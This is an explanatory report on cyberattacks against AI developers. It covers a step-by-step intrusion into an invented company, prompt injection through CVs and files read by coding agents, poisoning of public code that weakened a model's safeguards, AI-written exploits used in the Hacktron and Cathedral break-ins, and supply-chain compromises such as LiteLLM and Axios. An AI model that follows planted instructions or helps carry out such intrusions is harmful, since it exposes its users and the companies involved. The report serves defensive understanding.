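# Cyberattacks on AI developers and the race between attackers and defenders

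## What do attackers want from AI developers, and how does a break-in work?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and offer them to others. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Like other software companies, they use laptops, cloud accounts and data centres, and intruders break into their systems in much the same ways as they break into a bank's. AI developers differ in what they hold and what they sell. Their products read text from strangers and increasingly act on it inside customers' computers.

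Security engineers distinguish three kinds of harm. An attacker can read or copy secrets (loss of confidentiality), alter something others rely on (loss of integrity), or stop a system from working (loss of availability). In attacks on AI developers, the public worries mostly about copying, and alteration gets less attention than it deserves.

### What a developer has that others want

The best-known target is the file of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies the file can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the non-profit research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief therefore avoids nearly all of the expense,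 as well as the monitoring and restrictions that the developer imposes on paying customers. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect that file.

William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, doubted that the effort was worthwhile. He told the same outlet that it was already too late, because people knew how to train models and free weights were everywhere. His objection has force for models no better than open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, but much less for the far better models that states and rival companies would want.

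Algorithmic insights are know-how about building better models, such as a way of cleaning training data or a more efficient design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use the method would have to sell it. Insights are also so small that experts at RAND's workshop thought one as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

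Attackers also want customers' data. People paste contracts, medical questions and source code into chatbots, and a developer that stores those conversations holds material for extortion, fraud and espionage. Criminals value large numbers of conversations, though an intelligence service may care about a single person's account.

Attackers also want credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a computer system. With a stolen key to an AI service, an attacker can run queries in the owner's name and at the owner's expense. Computing power is valuable too, because a criminal who gains access to a developer's chips can use them to mine cryptocurrency or run a model without opening any customer files.

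Developers also ship software, from desktop applications to small libraries that other programmers build into their own products. An attacker who slips hostile code into one of these can reach everyone who installs it. That is a software supply-chain attack, and developers stand at both ends of it, since they install a great many components from other people. A model is a shipped product as well, and someone can tamper with it before release. IAPS's *AI Integrity*, from a policy institute that studies such sabotage, cites a researcher who, working alone, planted text in public code repositories and so weakened the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model, which had trained on it. (A safeguard is training or a filter meant to stop a model from carrying out harmful requests or planted instructions.)

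### Who goes after it

Criminals want things they can quickly turn into money, such as customer records to hold for ransom, access keys to resell, and chips to run their own work on. Spies can take longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes the same split across all industries in 2025, with criminal groups working for immediate impact while espionage groups and insiders tried to stay hidden for as long as possible. States have reason to take model weights and insights for economic or military advantage, and they have the means to do it. RAND's scale of attackers runs from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with a thousand specialists and up to $1 billion.

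A rival company wants the insights most, and it may not need to break in. It can hire the people who know them, or it can mount a distillation attack, in which it trains its own model, without permission, on large numbers of answers from the other company's model.

Insiders already have access that outside attackers must gain. They may act out of grievance, for money or under pressure, and a foreign intelligence service can try to get its own candidate hired. The people RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about several of the more exotic attacks but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The twenty experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, at the top of their list. Part of that concern is that employees may reveal secrets without meaning harm, for example by saying too much at a conference.

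Some attackers have permission. Companies hire penetration testers to break in and report how they did it, and many pay rewards to volunteers who find flaws. Hobbyists attack models for fun and publish the results. All of them use the same techniques as criminals, so defenders can rarely tell from a log entry alone which kind of attacker they are dealing with.

### A break-in, step by step

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages, which they called the kill chain, a military term. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a more detailed list of fourteen categories, with separate ones for stealing credentials and moving between machines. An invented case shows how the stages fit together.

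Larch is an imaginary company that trains a chatbot, sells it to law firms and publishes a free software library. In this example, a criminal group wants to steal the law firms' conversations with the chatbot and demand a ransom for them.

**Research.** The group reads conference programmes and job advertisements. It learns the name of an engineer, Ines, and which tools Larch's staff use.

**First entry.** Ines's laptop has a document viewer with a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. (The definition in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, also covers weak procedures and internal controls.) Nine days ago, the viewer's maker released a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, but Ines has not installed it. The group sends her a document containing an exploit, code or a procedure that uses a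 vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. She opens it during her exposure window, the time between when attackers could first exploit the flaw and when her laptop has the patch.

If the viewer's maker had not known of the flaw, it would have been a zero-day, and Ines would have had no patch to install. Attacks routinely begin before a patch exists. Kutscher estimates that the first exploitation comes, on average, seven days before the patch. But a few flaws that attackers exploited secretly for months can make such an average much earlier, and prompt patching still blocks attackers who try the flaw afterwards.

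Attackers got in by exploiting software vulnerabilities in 32 per cent of the intrusions Mandiant counted for 2025. Voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee or a help desk into granting access, accounted for 11 per cent, and email phishing for 6 per cent. In another 10 per cent, the intruders used a foothold from an earlier compromise, often by a different group. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials accounted for 9 per cent. These figures cover all of Mandiant's clients. Technology companies were the most frequent targets among them, at 17 per cent, but nobody has published a comparable count for AI developers alone.

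**Control of one machine.** The exploit installs a small program that survives a restart and connects to the group's server. The group can now type commands on the laptop almost as if sitting at Ines's desk, but it has not yet reached anything it wants.

**Theft of credentials.** The laptop holds the tokens that keep Ines logged in to Larch's systems and a key for her coding agent, an AI system that reads and writes code and runs commands for a developer. The group copies the tokens and the key. Kutscher reports that real intruders steal long-lived tokens like these, and that one credential-stealing program checked each machine for AI command-line tools and used them to search for configuration files.

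**Lateral movement** is the step from the first machine to others on the same or a connected network. Ines's key opens Larch's code repository, and from there the group gets into the build pipeline, the automated system that tests, assembles and publishes Larch's software. Build pipelines usually hold powerful credentials because they have to reach many other systems. One of the credentials in Larch's pipeline opens the storage that holds customers' conversations. The group uses no hacking tools at this stage. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, notes that intruders who move with legitimate credentials may be harder to spot than those who install their own remote-access programs.

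The group achieves its goal by copying the conversations out in small portions. With the same access, it could instead have altered the free library and reached every company that installs Larch's next release.

**Detection.** An alert shows the pipeline's account reading files it has never opened before, so an analyst at Larch cancels the credentials and disconnects the laptop. How much Larch has lost depends on how long the intruder has had access. Larch found the intruder itself, which many victims do not. In Mandiant's cases, organisations were the first to find the evidence 52 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent a year earlier.

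### The company, the model and the users' systems

News reports of a "hacked AI" can refer to quite different events. The criminals in the example attacked the company's staff, machines and accounts. They never sent the chatbot a message, so its safeguards played no part.

Attacks on the model need no break-in. A user with an ordinary account can try a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do something its safeguards should prevent. If it works, the user may get help with something dangerous, but gains no access to Larch's files or its other customers' conversations. A distillation attack also works through ordinary access, as a long series of questions. A break-in at the company can also defeat the model's safeguards, because a thief who takes the weights can run the model with no filter around it and retrain it to comply.

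Users' systems become a target once a customer connects the model to a mailbox, a browser or a folder of documents. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in material the model reads and the model follows it as an instruction. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it for interview. The model treats the instruction as if it came from the recruiter, although the recruiter typed nothing improper and the developer's network is untouched.

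*Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. Engineers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, mark which passages are only data, or try to detect planted text. But each of these measures imposes a distinction between instructions and data that a language model does not inherently make. The NCSC would rather designers treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", an assistant with real powers that an outsider can persuade it to use.

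Developers also use AI, so an attack on an AI user can also be an attack on a developer. Suppose Ines's coding agent reads a downloaded file and runs a command planted in it. Through this injection, the attacker has run a command on a laptop inside Larch. In 2024, RAND listed this route, which it called prompt-triggered code execution, among the ways to steal weights.

### One way in, many chances to notice

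Security people have long said that a defender must close every hole while an attacker needs only one. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, agreed but added that the defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder's presence to start a response. Intruders leave more signs with each machine they touch, so someone is more likely to notice an intrusion as it grows.

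An intruder's chance of going unnoticed depends heavily on how well defenders monitor their systems. Suppose an intruder has to take ten steps after the first entry, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on. The chance of getting through all ten unnoticed is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. If the chance of an alarm falls to 1 per cent per step, the intruder gets through about 90 per cent of the time. Bejtlich noted that detection is difficult because it depends on what the security team can see, and other departments often own the machines.

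Hutchins and colleagues went further than Bejtlich and concluded that such intruders have "no inherent advantage". An intruder must complete every stage, so one working defence at any stage stops the attempt. Intruders also reuse tools because building new ones each time takes a lot of resources, so a defender who has studied one attempt can recognise parts of the next. In their example campaign, intruders use a zero-day in December and again in March, with new packaging and a new means of delivery that defeat the earlier detections. The March attempt still fails because a defence at another stage stops it.

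This argument is persuasive for intruders who return after being caught once. It assumes a staff of analysts who reconstruct each attempt, and the newsletter essay *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* objects that the method is hard to carry out and expensive. Detection can also be slow. Mandiant found that the median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before anyone detected it, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Intruders using one stealthy program on network equipment stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators could no longer see how these intruders had got in. These figures probably make defenders look better than they are, since they count only intrusions that someone found. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

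How long an intruder needs also depends on what they want to steal. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which RAND thinks helps defenders because copying that much data is easier to monitor or prevent. An algorithmic insight may fit in one short message, so an intruder who has read it on Ines's screen doesn't need to copy any files.

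## How have outsiders got into OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems?

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed upcoming technologies, and took details of the company's designs from their messages. The public learned of the breach only in July 2024, when the New York Times reported it, citing two anonymous sources (Hollingworth, 2024, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems that held the GPT models' code or users' data.

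OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum hack at a company meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024), they saw no need to tell the public because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not call law enforcement because they did not believe the hacker had links to a foreign government. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" but did not say what it was, so how the hacker got in remains unknown.

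Those reasons make more sense for customer data than for design secrets, which a hacker without government backing can still sell to a government. At least one employee warned at the time that a future incident could seriously affect national security.

### From a profile picture to OpenAI's code

Far more is public about a break-in in July 2026, because the security researchers who carried it out wrote it up. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how a team from Hacktron, a small security firm, got from OpenAI's public help forum to its internal code repository in less than 72 hours. The team reported the flaws through OpenAI's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such reports.

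OpenAI's forum runs on Discourse, open-source software whose makers also host the site. Members can upload a profile picture. Discourse's usual image checker cannot read HEIF, a format that many phones use for photos, so Discourse passes HEIF files to a conversion program called ImageMagick, which uses a small library called libheif to decode them. Few people at OpenAI probably had any reason to know that the forum used libheif.

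The forum's copy of the libheif library had a vulnerability that let a malformed picture make it write data past the end of the memory set aside for that data. An attacker who controls the data may be able to run their own code on the server. The researchers uploaded such a picture and gained administrator control of the forum.

TechRadar's *'The prophecy is fulfilled'* (2026) reports that the flaw was not a zero-day, because libheif's maintainers had fixed it a year earlier without labelling the change as a security fix. Administrators often install security updates quickly and leave ordinary ones for later, and the forum was still running the old version. It had been exposed for about a year, though anyone checking only security notices would have missed this.

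At this point the researchers controlled only a support forum. But members log in to the forum with their OpenAI accounts through single sign-on, which lets one login open several services. The forum should have received proof of each member's identity that was valid only on the forum. Because OpenAI had misconfigured the system, whoever controlled the forum could take over the ChatGPT account of any user who logged in there. Several OpenAI employees had done so.

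The employees' accounts also gave Hacktron a way into other systems. People connect ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to other services so that the AI can work with their files. Hacktron lists GitHub (where programmers store and review code), Slack and email among the services it could in theory have reached. It used one employee's Codex to open a pull request in OpenAI's main internal repository. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect. The researchers chose this as proof of access because it didn't require them to read anything sensitive. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that they neither studied nor downloaded the source code.

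According to Hacktron's timeline, its team gained control of the forum between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC on 25 July and sent OpenAI a first report between 08:00 and 10:00. The team then reached the employees' accounts, opened the pull request and stopped at about 15:30. It got from the forum to OpenAI's code in less than eleven hours, including the time spent on the report.

OpenAI confirmed a repair at 22:49, roughly 14 hours after that report. Punto Informatico's *Ricercatori hanno usato Claude per colpire OpenAI* says the company narrowed the forum's access permissions and revoked all the tokens. Discourse had a fix ready two days later. It also began processing images in a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment that limits what a hijacked decoder can reach. Organisations that run Discourse on their own servers still have to rebuild their installations, since older ones may contain the flawed library.

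OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because its programme excluded testing of the forum. OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, according to the same outlet, so the fullest account of the decisive step comes from Hacktron, which exploited it. Hacktron has a commercial interest in making the story impressive, as it sells security testing and its write-up invites readers to get in touch. But OpenAI accepted and paid for the finding, and a banner on Hacktron's *Security Advisories* page now says that OpenAI is working with the firm to find more vulnerabilities.

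The researchers took over people's ChatGPT accounts without needing to get past the model's safeguards, but the headline of CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) suggests an attack on the chatbot itself.

### What Claude did

Hacktron used two of Anthropic's models. According to Punto Informatico, Claude Opus 4.8 helped the team find the flaw in the image library but could not turn it into a working exploit. TechRadar's *White hat hackers breach OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude in under 72 hours* quotes the researchers as saying it "struggled across several sessions". After Anthropic released Opus 5, the team used it to run an agent in a loop against a local copy of Discourse, and had a working exploit within a few hours.

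The step Opus 4.8 failed at is also hard for people. Crashing a program with a bad file is often easy, but to take control of it, an attacker has to work out how the program arranges its memory and craft the file so that the stray data lands exactly where the attacker needs it. This difficulty has long helped defenders, because many known flaws never led to practical attacks. If a model can do this work in hours, flaws that administrators judged too hard to exploit deserve another look.

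One success is weak evidence of how the two models compare in general. Opus 5 worked on a flaw already found in the earlier sessions, and nobody compared the two models under the same conditions. Tom's Hardware says that the model wrote the exploit, but the researchers uploaded the image and carried out the rest of the attack by hand. The researchers estimate that the whole operation took an agent a few days and people a few hours.

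They also had permission that a criminal would lack. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that they used a "special version" of Claude that Anthropic offers to "qualified cybersecurity practitioners". This version relaxes some of the restrictions on cyber work. The case shows what Opus 5 can do with safeguards loosened for a vetted customer. An attacker with an ordinary account would first have had to get past the usual safeguards.

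Much other software uses the same library, and over two months three Hacktron researchers tested versions of the exploit against companies besides OpenAI, including Slack and Meta. They spent less than $3,000 on Claude in total, and it adapted the exploit to each company within a day or two. That sum is near the bottom of RAND's scale of attackers, although it excludes the wages of three skilled people.

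The researchers sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors. TechRadar quotes them as saying that, as far as they knew, only the e-commerce company Shopify noticed. Others may have noticed without telling the researchers, since an outside tester cannot see every alarm inside a company. Still, Bejtlich's argument that a defender needs only one sign of an intruder assumes that someone investigates that sign, and a crashing image processor is easy to mistake for an ordinary bug.

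### Cathedral and Anthropic

Three months later, a start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic through its bug bounty that it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Cathedral was founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's now defunct cost-cutting office. The Washington Post reported the break-in on 26 October 2026. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed. The company then deployed AI agents, which took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in third-party business software.

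The two attempts do not seem to have had the same target. РБК-Украина's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, a Ukrainian summary of the Post's report, says that the researchers spent the first days on Anthropic's own well-protected software, then switched to outside services that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and administration. Anthropic describes the same sequence. The agents may well have been faster than people would have been, but they also had an easier target, and the published facts are not enough to separate the two effects.

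The agents reached transcripts of meetings, information about salaries and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic added that Cathedral had obtained contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach the company's source code, the model weights or users' conversations with Claude.

Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic describes the systems involved as a "limited set" used for sales, human resources and IT. It says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it shut off the access the same day, and that it has no evidence of anyone else using the same flaws. Cathedral's report called the result "a wake-up call for every company in America". An unnamed senior Trump administration official told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese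 might not be far behind.

Both descriptions can be accurate. Anthropic's list names systems but not what people write in them, and according to РБК-Украина the Slack messages included employees' discussions of new frontier models. If those discussions touched on how the models work, Cathedral was close to algorithmic insights, though far from the weights. One developer had resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly criticised its reliance on ordinary workplace messaging for critical matters. But the discussions may have concerned only something like a launch date, and neither side has said what was in the messages.

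Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the bounty programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done. The flaws Cathedral found were real whether or not it broke the rules, but full disclosure helps a company recover from an intrusion. Defenders must decide which passwords and tokens to replace, which customers to warn and which machines to rebuild. If they do not know where the intruder went, they must either assume the worst or risk leaving something open. A tester who withholds part of the record leaves the company with some of the same problems that a criminal would.

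Cathedral sells offensive and defensive cyber operations to the American military and government, so a story about agents breaking into a leading AI company in half a day is good advertising. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a Bulgarian report, adds that Cathedral was only a few months old, that investors already valued it at $1.4 billion, and that at least three federal agencies had signed contracts with it. The administration that employs the worried official had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic confirmed the break-in, but these interests are a reason to treat the more dramatic descriptions with care. Anthropic also had a reason to play the break-in down, because it was preparing to sell shares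 to the public.

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. One member had access through work for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's online address from the pattern of earlier addresses. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The group could query the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access by closing the account.

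### Other people's software and shared logins

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the 2023 hacker got in. In the three cases from 2026, the first weakness was in another company's software or systems: an image library inside hosted forum software, the business products that Cathedral's agents attacked, and a contractor's environment. Like other companies, AI developers buy their forum, personnel, sales and chat systems from outside suppliers, and they usually cannot inspect the code or repair it themselves. After Cathedral's report, Anthropic could only switch off the affected products and wait for their makers to confirm that they had fixed the flaws.

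A customer can, however, limit what an outside service can open. OpenAI did not control the image library, but it did control the sign-on system. If the forum's tokens had worked only on the forum, Hacktron would have ended up with just a list of members and their posts. Limiting every account and token to what its job requires is an old rule that security engineers call least privilege. It is tedious to apply because each new connection between two services requires another decision about permissions, and employees want their tools to work together. Coding agents make these decisions more important, because an employee who connects Codex to the company's repository allows anyone logged in to his ChatGPT account to propose changes to its code.

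Shared sign-on also helps defenders. Without it, employees would keep separate passwords for dozens of services, reuse some of them and leave old accounts open after changing jobs. A central login system lets the company require strong proof of identity for every service and cut off access to all of them at once. OpenAI closed the route on the day of the report, before Discourse had a patch, by revoking tokens centrally. However, one wrong setting in the central system can expose every service that relies on it.

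Bug bounties can miss this kind of mistake. OpenAI's programme excluded the forum, presumably because OpenAI cannot give strangers permission to attack another company's servers. Discourse runs its own bounty. A researcher who followed both sets of rules could have found the image flaw under one programme and perhaps the sign-on flaw under the other, but neither flaw alone would have looked like a route to OpenAI's source code. Hacktron found the route by crossing from one company's systems into the other's. Criminals would do the same, so a company that wants to find such chains of flaws first has to arrange joint tests with its suppliers.

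There is no public evidence that anyone reached model weights in any of the four cases. Anthropic has said so about Cathedral, and reports on the 2023 case say that the hacker stayed outside the systems that held OpenAI's code. Hacktron's case is less certain because the team deliberately stopped as soon as it had proved its access. Repositories often contain credentials for other systems. When a poisoned software package infected two OpenAI employees' devices in May 2026, the malware copied some credentials from repositories those employees could open, according to The Hacker News. An intruder in Hacktron's position could have gone on from the repository to the weights, depending on how well OpenAI separates the two.

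How these four cases became public also affects what they show. Two are known because the intruders wanted credit, and testers who want credit have reason to take the easiest route and stop early, unlike spies. The forum theft stayed inside OpenAI for more than a year after the staff meeting, and became public only because two people talked to a newspaper. It is also the only one of the four in which an intruder is known to have taken algorithmic insight, or something close to it. Prosecutors suspect a similar aim in the case of a former OpenAI employee, arrested in October 2026 and accused of hiding a recording device in the company's offices. Employees need to exchange messages and talk to do their work, and the secure storage that developers build for model weights doesn't protect those exchanges.

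## How does one poisoned software package reach many AI developers?

Hacktron got into OpenAI's forum through an accidental flaw in an image library. An attacker who can publish new versions of a library doesn't need a flaw, because the library's users will install and run whatever is published under its name. Between March and May 2026, attackers poisoned four widely used free software packages in this way. Malicious code ran in one of OpenAI's build pipelines and on two of its employees' devices. A company that supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta linked a breach of its systems to one of the four packages.

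### Software made from other people's parts

Programmers rarely write all of a program's code themselves. To send a request over the web or unpack a file, they install a package, a ready-made component that someone else has published, usually for free. JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from a public registry called npm, and Python programmers use one called PyPI. Anyone can open an account and publish packages on either registry.

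Packages depend on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, so a developer who installs ten may receive several hundred. Almost nobody reads all of their code, and many of the authors are volunteers the developer has never heard of.

Software projects often accept a range of versions of a package, such as "any release of version 1", and the installer picks the newest one that fits. Programmers like this because they get fixes automatically, but it also lets in malicious releases.

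Installing a package can also run code. npm lets authors include a script that runs during installation, to do jobs such as preparing the package for a particular type of computer. The script has the same permissions as the person who runs the install command, so on a programmer's laptop it can read the programmer's keys and tokens. Suiche, who grouped more than 230,000 security advisories by pattern, found 549 advisories for npm packages that collect keys and tokens this way and send them to an outside server. Build pipelines are better targets than laptops because they install packages all day with nobody watching and often hold the keys for publishing software.

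### From a security scanner to a data supplier

Trivy is a free program from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run it automatically in their build pipelines. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's own pipeline and stole a powerful access token, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. According to the vulnerability record on Mondoo's site, the replacement took a few days, and the attackers could have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

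On 19 March, the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also changed versions that people were already using. Programmers often refer to a version by its tag, a label that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone who controls the project can point the tag at different code. The attackers did this to nearly all the tags of the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service (Aqua's account gives both 75 and 76, out of 77). They copied the original authors' names and dates onto the replacement code. Their program stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

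The Trivy team noticed after about three hours, though some of the poisoned code remained available until the next morning. On 22 March the attackers returned, uploaded more malicious copies and published some of Aqua's internal code.

LiteLLM, a free Python library that connects programs to many different AI services, used Trivy in its build pipeline. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), describe three mistakes that together gave the attackers the next credential. The pipeline downloaded Trivy without specifying a version, all the pipeline's steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent keys for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. The poisoned copy of Trivy could therefore read keys it didn't need.

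On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. They didn't change the public source code on GitHub, so anyone who checked it there would have found nothing wrong. The first version stole credentials only when a program loaded the infected part of the library. The second added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so it stole credentials even if nobody used LiteLLM after installing it, according to Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026). LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a server whose address resembled LiteLLM's own.

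PyPI blocked both versions after about 40 minutes, which was still long enough to do damage. Frameworks for building AI agents include LiteLLM as a component, so some people installed it without choosing to. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. It also says that the project owner's account closed the public warning on GitHub while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion, and concludes that attackers had probably taken over the account.

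Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack, and that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

It is unclear how the attackers got from LiteLLM into Mercor's systems. A summary of The Cyber Express' *Mercor Cyberattack Linked to LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* says they used a stolen credential for Tailscale, a service that gives staff access to a company's private network. This would fit with the malware collecting every secret it could find, but nobody has confirmed it. The amount stolen is also unclear, because the reported figures differ and come from criminals who wanted to be paid. The Record reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, whereas The Cyber Express gives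 a claim of about four terabytes.

AI developers had reason to worry whichever figure was right. Their orders to a data supplier are a form of algorithmic insight because they show which skills the developers want a model to learn and how they judge a good answer. Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. It also mentions a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The three developers' plans could be at risk even if none of them had installed LiteLLM or made a mistake.

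Investigators attribute the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks to a criminal group called TeamPCP. The program that stole credentials through Trivy contained the group's name, which another group could have put there to mislead investigators. Aqua still considers the attribution plausible because the program resembles TeamPCP's earlier tools. Google's analysts also name the group.

### Axios and OpenAI's signing certificate

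A week after the LiteLLM attack, a different group poisoned Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send requests over the web. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the library's two release lines is usually downloaded over 100 million times a week and the other 83 million times. The researchers, who work for Google, attribute the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group linked to North Korea, because the malware was an updated version of a program the group had used before and some of the servers used in the attack had links to its earlier operations.

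The attackers began by deceiving the lead maintainer of Axios, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes his account. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as a company's founder invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding and what he presumes were fake staff profiles. He then joined a video meeting that seemed to have several participants. He saw a message that something on his computer was out of date and installed the missing item, which gave the attackers remote control of his machine.

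They got his npm credentials from that computer. The account had two-factor login, according to Datadog Security Labs, but that offers little protection once an intruder controls a computer where the owner is already logged in.

Shortly after midnight UTC on 31 March, the attackers released a version of Axios that depended on a new package of their own. The package's installation script downloaded a remote-control program for the computer's operating system (Windows, macOS or Linux), then tried to delete itself and restore the file that had started it. Outsiders noticed within about 40 minutes and posted warnings on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another member of the project pointed out the deletions and contacted npm, which removed the malicious versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

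During those three hours, one of OpenAI's build pipelines installed the poisoned Axios. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) says this pipeline signed the company's macOS applications, including ChatGPT and Codex. A developer signs an application with a secret key and a certificate so that a user's computer can check who made it. An attacker with OpenAI's key and certificate could have made malware look like genuine OpenAI software.

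OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not taken the certificate, partly because of the order in which the pipeline ran its steps. It replaced the certificate anyway and gave Mac users about a month, until 8 May, to update their applications. Cancelling the old certificate at once might have stopped people from opening applications they had just downloaded, so OpenAI instead arranged with Apple to block the approval of any new software signed with it.

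### Packages that spread themselves

In the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, someone had to choose each new target. A worm, which is malware that copies itself from one victim to the next, can spread without anyone choosing targets. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of npm packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for credentials. If it found one that could publish on npm, it added itself to the programmer's own packages and released new versions, which spread the worm to the people who installed them.

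Such a worm spreads like an epidemic. If each infected publisher infects more than one other on average, infections keep rising until someone removes the packages or cancels the credentials. Most people who install a package do not publish any, so the worm can steal their secrets but cannot spread through them. It therefore grows fastest through components that other package authors use.

One such attack started in May 2026 with TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. The attackers sent the project a proposed change, as anyone may. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that an automatic job ran the attackers' code to test how the change would affect the size of the software. The job had few permissions, but it could write to a cache, a store of downloaded components that the project keeps to save time. The process that publishes TanStack's releases used the same cache, so the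 attackers could reach it without stealing a maintainer's password.

The attackers put malicious files in the cache, emptied their proposal and closed it. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, and the release process started and loaded the poisoned files. For each release, TanStack's pipeline obtains a temporary token for publishing on npm instead of keeping a permanent key. The malware read this token from the computer's memory and used it to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in two bursts about six minutes apart. According to Tenable's entry on the attack, they came out under TanStack's trusted identity, so a check of who had published them would have found nothing wrong.

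An outside researcher posted a full description about half an hour after the first malicious versions appeared. TanStack had no alert system of its own and says it was lucky, because the malware broke the project's tests, which drew attention to it. Removing the malicious versions took longer than detecting them because npm does not let authors withdraw a package that other packages depend on. TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove them, and people could still install them in the meantime.

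The malware also searched for other packages that its victims maintained and republished them with a copy of itself inside. *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026), a roundup of security companies' findings, counts at least 169 affected packages by the next day but warns that counts differed and were still changing. The list includes the libraries that Mistral, a French AI developer, publishes for its customers on npm and PyPI. The attackers called the campaign "Mini Shai-Hulud". heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket, a company that monitors packages, suspects TeamPCP of carrying it out.

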